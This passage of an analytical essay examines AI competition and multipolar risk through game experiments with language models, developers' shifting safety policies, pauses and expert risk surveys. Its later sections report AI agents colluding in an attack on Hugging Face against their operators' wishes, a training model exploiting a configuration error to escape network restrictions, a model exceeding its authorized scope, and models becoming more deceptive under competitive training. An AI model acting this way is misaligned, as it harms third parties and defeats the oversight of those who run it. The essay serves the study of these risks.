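Low scores don't refute Kosoy either, because she assumed systems that could inspect each other and make enforceable deals. Without those abilities, a perfectly loyal system would refuse to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma unless its user cared about the other side. The stag hunt is a fairer test of what a loyal system can achieve, because both users want the same outcome. The models reached that outcome 57% of the time, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

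Users may prefer less cooperative systems, because in a prisoner's dilemma such a system earns its user more than a cooperative one would, whatever the other side does. If companies choose their AI systems by results, the cooperative ones could lose customers. Choosing a system would then be a prisoner's dilemma too.

Training AI systems to compete successfully might have a similar effect on them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences, and the models became more deceptive. Unlike the game experiments, this one tests whether competition changes a model. The result supports Alexander's claim that rivals who compete for one thing will sacrifice others, although simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real customers, who can complain, talk to each other or sue.

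### Language models in the race game

*Humans Are More Diverse* tests repeated competition, using the race in which two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. The researchers compared 420 records of play from seven models with 340 from human players. These are the shares of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
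| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average on this measure is close to the human average, but people play in many different ways. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

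Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, and almost never when it was 90%. Its overall rate of 33% suggests that it mostly chose Safe at 60% as well. If each player must always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe, these choices are the best for both players at each risk level. Without making an agreement, two copies of the model playing each other therefore came close to the results a good agreement would have given them.

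Other models would be less useful partners, since a player that never reacts to its opponent cannot deter cheating. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next move. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, and only 4% for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano was the most careful player, but a rival could probably take advantage of it without provoking a reaction.

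The instructions had a bigger effect than the model's own tendencies. Several models received a description of the executive they were acting for, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-tolerant raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own appetite for risk had made almost no difference. A careful model may therefore offer little protection if a company under pressure can make it reckless by changing a sentence in its instructions.

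With three to five players, GPT-5-nano's rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 16% to 27%, and GPT-5.4-nano's from 84% to 87%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. Armstrong and colleagues' model usually predicts more risk-taking with more teams, but this experiment can't isolate the effect of adding players because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

Some of the models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It remembered the rules 97% of the time, but it correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Presenting the same game through different stories changed its share of Unsafe choices by as much as 34 percentage points. The stronger models may have understood the game far better, but the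 researchers did not test them in the same detail. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory.

### Agents that cooperated against their operators' wishes

In all these experiments, the models acted for imaginary users. The models were also far less capable than the systems Kosoy had in mind, which would be able to redesign themselves and negotiate for governments. Nobody has tested how such systems would bargain when real users' money or safety depended on the result. Researchers could still learn more from today's models by having them negotiate for real clients with conflicting interests and comparing the deals with those human negotiators reach.

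Some evidence comes from outside these games. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although none of the people running the test wanted them to. This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' terms. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described the agents' collaboration in an August report.

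The agents showed that AI systems can already cooperate in large numbers without anyone arranging it, which removes one possible doubt about Kosoy's argument. But her argument also requires them to cooperate for their users, and these agents did the opposite. The incident does not prove her wrong, because she assumed that single-single alignment had already been solved. It does mean that skill at cooperation could make matters worse if AI systems develop it before single-single alignment is solved.

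## What developers have done under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety policies to allow for less careful rivals. In 2026 both also slowed down, even though no binding agreement made their rivals do the same. Their behavior only partly fits the simplest version of a race to the bottom, in which each company weakens its safeguards whenever a rival comes close and none slows down alone.

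### How close the competitors are

Competition can push developers this hard only if they are close enough to overtake each other. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

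These figures count a company overtaking its own best model as a change of lead, so the lead has passed between companies less often than the 17 changes suggest. Anthropic did not lead between 2024 and June 2026, when its Claude Fable 5 scored 161, only one point more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported.

Other competitors are further behind. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. By these measures the field is multipolar. A developer that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead to several others.

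Automated AI research could end this. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. Suppose the leading company is four months ahead when its AI systems begin to make its research five times faster. When its rival reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made another 20 months of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability is five times as large even though the rival is still only four months behind.

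Computing power could have a similar effect. If AI systems do most of the research, progress depends less on hiring good researchers and more on having enough chips to run the systems. A company that controlled most of the chips could then pull ahead of an equally skilled rival. Spies might close the gap by stealing the results. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions this among the reasons some analysts doubt that any lead would last.

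### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The new version allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision.

OpenAI set four conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. If that means more protective than the rival's, two companies with this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely. On a hypothetical scale of protection from 0 to 10, a company at 8 with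 a rival at 3 could drop to 4 but not to 3. A third company without the rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards by weakening its own. OpenAI alone also decides whether it has met its conditions.

A company in a stag hunt would want a rule like this, because it prefers to be careful as long as its rivals are. But OpenAI could also want such a rule without fearing that it will lose. If criminals can already get dangerous help from an unprotected system, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before but still inconvenience honest customers.

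Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to pause training temporarily if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that requirement with plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

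Anthropic said its reason for changing the policy was a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy, but it thought such a situation likely enough to prepare for.

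The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. An appendix lists them for "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
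| It has strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that costs no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, although Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger in that case. The second promise is also hard to trigger because it requires every competitor to provide strong evidence of care. If each of five competitors is 80% likely to do so, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is only 33%.

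Of the evidence here, this policy comes closest to a company's own description of a stag hunt, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would not want to keep a promise to match careful rivals. But a company that only wanted to keep racing could make the same promise, counting on never having to keep it.

There were other reasons for the change besides competition. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they could help someone build a weapon. The company also complained of slow government action and expected that no company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone. It cited RAND's finding that the highest of RAND's security standards, meant to stop the most capable state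 hackers, was "currently not possible".

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also points out that the company had a reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so could force a costly pause. Dropping the promise to pause removed that incentive, so a weaker promise could lead to more honest reports about risk. It is difficult to say whether the public is safer as a result.

Anthropic also has evidence that competition can raise standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months of its first one in 2023. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In his second pacing essay, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice once a few people have cited it. Good safety practices would then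 help a company recruit staff whatever its rivals do, so this would be neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. However, a company gives up far less by publishing a policy than by stopping a training run.

The new policy also does not prevent Anthropic from stopping. Anthropic (2026) said in an April clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

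### Slowing down alone

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework again after its Astra model came close to a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. If every job needed 20% more computing, a fixed stock of chips would complete about a sixth fewer jobs. By accepting this overhead, OpenAI showed that it does not always put speed first.

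On September 20, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a configuration error to get around its network restrictions and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

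In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company would hold back when it needed more time. OpenAI now also requires a written argument that a model is safe and more evidence of good behaviour during training, and says these requirements slow its releases.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the pause set it back competitively, and that it made decisions like this without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI's account suggests that it thought carrying on was too dangerous for OpenAI itself, so the pause was worthwhile whatever others did, which fits neither game.

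It might have been too dangerous for several reasons. OpenAI's test agents had already attacked Hugging Face in July, and a second serious attack could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. A model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product. The law had also begun to matter, since OpenAI has published a separate framework to explain how its safety practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union. These reasons all apply to harm that people could trace to OpenAI. They would give the company much less reason to prevent a harm like the Production Web, for which many companies share responsibility.

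Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay is harder to attribute to an emergency, because Amodei said on 30 November that no safety incident had caused it. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

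Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, that delay would use up almost half the lead, and an 11-day pause would use up about an eighth. Neither would erase an average American lead over Chinese developers.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's announced delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check that it changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It had also disclosed the delay in its October filing for the share sale, which listed slower progress as a risk to investors. The newsletter accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in that filing carries legal risk.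 It objects to Anthropic presenting the same delay as a business risk before the sale and as leadership on safety afterwards.

Self-interest could also explain part of the delay. Anyone who stole the weights would have the finished model without paying to train it, so Anthropic would have reason to protect them even if it cared only about profit. Self-interest explains the alignment work less well, though customers do prefer systems that follow instructions. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model earlier, from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

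Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of Amodei's plan. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would take advantage of its rivals' delays this way. But Google may have finished models that met its own safety standards, and a release date does not show how much testing came before it. The releases would be evidence of a race to the bottom only if Google tested less because its rivals were close.

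### Asking rivals to slow down too

AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July also wanted tools, which did not yet exist, for coordinating a slowdown. This request fits a stag hunt, in which players would want ways to check on each other. But employees do not decide what their companies do, and they may worry more about safety than shareholders do.

Amodei gave two reasons when he called for a slower pace in September. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in the Hugging Face attack a large group of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could have learned little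 about these dangers from the weak models of the time.

Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which bank supervisors sometimes have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that rival leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon endorsed a slower pace. By November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had started working with evaluators. If so, the company kept its pledge, but the only evidence so far is its own account.

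Letting in outside evaluators makes sense in a stag hunt but would achieve less in a strict prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic may also benefit because an outside inspection can reassure customers and investors. An evaluator could check a delay that other outsiders cannot see, which would answer part of the complaint in Tech Trenches.

The plan's next step, an agreement among companies in democratic countries, runs into the antitrust problem. This is especially harmful in a stag hunt, because the companies might all prefer to be careful but be unable to exchange the promises that would make being careful safe. They can still announce what they would do if others did the same, as Anthropic did in its policy.

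OpenAI made two proposals of this kind in November. On the 22nd its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can monitor their systems better. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he expected AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and feared that safety research would not keep up.

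Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A limit would forbid developers to go below an agreed perplexity until they reached a safety milestone.

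Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories would find it hard to compare perplexity figures, and that the measure does not capture the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. A developer could therefore stay at the limit and still make its system much more capable. The values OpenAI published came from its internal code, so outsiders could not verify them. Pachocki's proposal also did not specify the safety milestone or who would check that a developer had reached it.

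Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wanted common standards so that careful developers would not lose ground, and cited the cost of the September pause as a reason. They favoured "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed" over an outright win for one company (quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

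They also warned that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its capabilities grew far beyond what people could understand. Their view here is closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues than to Christiano's. But their proposal left open how to enforce the limits, so it would not stop a company from exceeding them while others waited.

### What governments have added

The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no penalty for a careless company, so it suits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma. The companies may have signed because complying with a voluntary accord costs less than complying with a law, or because they wanted to stay on good terms with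 the president.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones, although it can use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every leading developer, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

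The difference between waiting 14 days and waiting 60 to 90 gives a rough idea of how much competition matters to Anthropic. If the company believes every developer should wait the longer period, it is doing between a sixth and a quarter of that on its own. This puts it between a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who would not wait at all, and a company with no fear of falling behind, which would wait the full period. But Anthropic also calls the 14-day rule an experiment, so it may have started with a short period for practical reasons.

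Cooperation between the United States and China depends partly on what each government believes about the other. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. They argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

If they are right about China, the United States may be moving fast because it expects China to, which would give China a reason to do the same and turn a stag hunt into a race. But China is seven months behind, and it may look restrained because it cannot go faster. American export controls on advanced chips are intended to keep it behind. Amodei wants to maintain these controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety, and China may reasonably wonder whether the cooperation is meant to preserve America's lead.

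Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. This is a small step, but the channel could help prevent something like Critch's Flash War, since each side could ask about a strange event before retaliating. Neither side has to slow its AI development to use the channel. Both gain from avoiding an accidental war, so neither has much reason to cheat, and they can cooperate on this even if they distrust each other about everything else.

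### Whether limits would protect the leaders

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including Cory Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, raised much the same objection to Amodei's November essay that David Sacks had raised to the September plan. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

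The companies have a commercial interest in some of these rules. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares when Amodei published the essay, and open-weight competitors were only about four months behind the best closed models. If every developer had to pay for audits and embedded evaluators, the cost would be a much larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. A regulator could reduce this problem by exempting companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

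A speed limit is less obviously good for the leaders. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a law with the same scope would slow the leaders while their followers caught up. A fixed limit on capability would do this even more clearly. If the leaders had to stop for six months, open-weight developers who were four months behind could catch up, provided their progress did not depend on the leaders' newer models. The criticism that regulation protects incumbents therefore applies more to costly licensing than to a limit on the frontier.

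Some critics worry that the leaders are not slowing down enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. A company could also set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that this is possible and that staying in front speeds up the whole field, but thinks the leading company has more influence over the rest.

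## Attempts to put numbers on the risk

The record shows that rivals affect AI developers' safety decisions, but every estimate of how likely this competition is to end in catastrophe is a judgment, because there are no past cases to count.

In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity dies out this century because two or more cultures race to the bottom on control of AI. He gave a unipolar takeover about 3%. In October 2024, he still ranked a slow version of the multipolar route, industrial dehumanization, above an early loss of control over AGI.

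These figures do not settle his argument with Christiano. Christiano could accept the 10% figure and still count most of that risk as misalignment, because a race to the bottom on control ends with AI systems that people no longer control.

### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett put a different question to a larger group. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Each respondent had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

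| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world |
| Influence-seeking systems | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, leave people extinct or powerless |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people want, and people permanently lose some influence |
| War | People fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI |
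| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |
| Other | Anything else |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other", but respondents disagreed a lot. For superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, yet 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

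None of the survey's options is specific to multipolar failure. Two involve several AI systems, but those systems are misaligned. The war option could cover wars that result from a failed bargain or from plain aggression. Critch published the Production Web seven months after the survey, and a respondent who knew the story could have put it under easy-to-measure goals or under "other", depending on whether they agreed with Christiano about it. The 20% for "other" is therefore not an estimate of multipolar failure.

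The medians cannot be added either. The medians for the three scenarios with misaligned systems sum to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent gave those scenarios 50% in total. This can happen because many respondents gave a low figure to one of the three and a high figure to another.

A share of the risk also doesn't show how large the total risk is. Two researchers could both attribute 20% of the risk to war, but if one puts the chance of an AI existential catastrophe at 5% and the other at 50%, war accounts for 1 percentage point of the first estimate and 10 percentage points of the second.

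In the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Schuett acknowledged problems with the "mutual exclusivity" of the scenarios and advised readers to treat the results only as signposts. A reader complained that the survey seemed to lump together catastrophes from using AI too much with those from using it too little. The reply was that this grouping was justified because different decisions about AI could have prevented both, but that the instructions should have made it clear.

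### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues asked about a nearer and less extreme danger in a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The results came out in June 2026.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The severity score is the average level, weighted by points. The panel's score for competitive dynamics was 3.49, close to the 3.5 that results from giving 15 points to minor harm, 35 to substantial, 35 to severe and 15 to catastrophic.

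The experts did this twice, first assuming that organizations and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
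| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI with misaligned goals | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3.44 or less | at least 5% | 5–10% |

Some of these entries are inferred from other results. The figure for misaligned goals fell by 8 points to 9%, so it started at about 17%. Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe. They were also not among the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigation, and no risk fell below 5%, so their mitigated figure was between 5% and 10%. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart, plots all 24 risks with and without mitigation.

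Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score, but the experts thought it less likely to cause a catastrophe than the two risks it tied with. They must have assigned more of their points to the levels just below catastrophe, such as severe harm, which includes up to a million deaths. The intervals overlap so much that the exact order means little. These intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, and do not account for the possibility that the whole field is wrong.

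Each expert also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 68 people rated competitive dynamics, 109 rated multi-agent risks, and 125 rated misaligned goals. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. The answers to another question may show this effect. All 272 experts could choose up to three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and competitive dynamics did not reach the top five.

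The experts' comments show how much some of them included under competition. One described it as "upstream" of many other risks. Another counted suicides linked to chatbots, reasoning that competition encourages companies to keep users engaged. A third called multi-agent systems more a catalyst for other risks than a risk in themselves. Experts who think this way may give competition a high score because of disasters that others counted under dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

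### What mitigation would change

With mitigation, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about 58%, compared with 39% to 47% for the other risks that had figures both with and without mitigation. This could mean that the experts thought competition was unusually easy to manage. One of them argued that developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police each other, pay for shared safety research and set minimum standards. The expert thought a little government encouragement might be enough to start it, but was less sure about competition between countries.

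Saeri and colleagues offer two other explanations for large falls: mitigation may already be under way, and a higher estimate has further to fall. The second cannot fully explain the fall for competition, since the estimate for power centralization started higher and ended at 11%.

But the 7% offers limited reassurance, because the experts had to assume that organizations and governments would make the mitigation effort, and in a race the hard part is getting rivals to make it. An expert who accepted both averages and saw a 20% chance of such an effort would put the overall risk at 14.7%, much closer to the figure for business as usual. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary standards and another a binding treaty.

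The last round ended eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and almost a year before developers began calling for a slower pace. Those events could raise or lower an estimate.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

It would be tempting to set the panel's 16.6% beside Critch's 10% and conclude that the experts were more worried than he was. The two figures describe very different events:

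| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Extinction through a multipolar race | This century | 10% or more |
| 2020 survey | Existential catastrophe, already assumed | No deadline | Medians of 10–12.5% for each named scenario |
| Delphi study | For example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion lost | Five years | 16.6% for competitive dynamics |

A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study but not in the other two. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year.

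The estimates also depend on the length of the period they cover. If the chance stayed at 16.6% in every five years until 2100, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 93%. Critch's 10% is for a much rarer event over a much longer period. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would hardly show up in a five-year forecast, because a loss of influence that took 30 years would have barely begun by then.

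Forecasting tournaments suggest how much the definition can matter. Saeri and colleagues report that participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, using a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

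### Counting the same disaster twice

Even with one definition and one deadline, the estimates for competition and misalignment would overlap. Imagine 100 possible AI disasters, of which 60 involve a misaligned system, 70 involve competition and 40 involve both:

| | Competition | No competition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **No misalignment** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
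| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Adding 60 and 70 gives 130 disasters out of 100. The 40 that involve both appear twice, and only 90 involve either.

Suppose that two experts agree about every one of these disasters but have to put each under a single heading. One puts the 40 shared cases under misalignment and reports that competition accounts for 30% of the risk. The other puts them under competition and reports 70%. The experts disagree only about how to label the shared cases, but they would seem to disagree strongly about the danger of competition. If the overall chance of disaster were 10%, their estimates for competition would be 3% and 7%.

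The Delphi experts' answers on competitive dynamics and misaligned goals also do not show how much the two risks overlap. If every catastrophe from one were also a catastrophe from the other, the chance of at least one would be about 17%. If they never overlapped, it would be about 34%.

The 30 disasters with competition but no misalignment matter most to the claim that multipolar failure is a distinct category. Critch's estimate does not measure that group, and neither do the two surveys.

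### Better questions

A better survey would ask the same people about the same outcome by the same date. It would also ask what would prevent the catastrophe, so that nobody had to choose a heading for a disaster with two causes. The test of whether alignment or coordination alone would be enough translates into four questions. These are the answers of an imaginary expert who puts the overall risk at 10%, thinks the 100 disasters above are representative, and believes that removing either factor would prevent every disaster that involves it:

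| What is the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 ... | Answer |
|---|---|
| as things stand? | 10% |
| if every AI system did what its owner wanted? | 4% |
| if everyone affected could make and enforce agreements? | 3% |
| if both were true? | 1% |

Alignment alone removes 6 points of risk, coordination alone removes 7, and the two together remove 9. Assuming that no disaster needs both remedies at once, 4 points of the risk (6 + 7 − 9) can be removed by either remedy, and another 3 only by coordination.

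The same questions would reveal real disagreements between experts. One expert might think that in half of the 40 shared cases, somebody would have built the misaligned system even without a race. Perfect coordination would then prevent 50 disasters instead of 70, and the answer to the third question would be 5% instead of 3%.

Perfect remedies are hard to imagine, so the survey should also ask about realistic ones, such as a one-year delay by all leading developers or a US-China treaty with inspections. Experts would need to estimate separately how likely each measure is and how much it would help, which would avoid the difficulty with the Delphi study's 7%.

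Nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction, so the survey could include some forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, such as whether developers will test less when a rival gets closer. Researchers could then see whether the people most worried about competition were also the best at predicting its effects.
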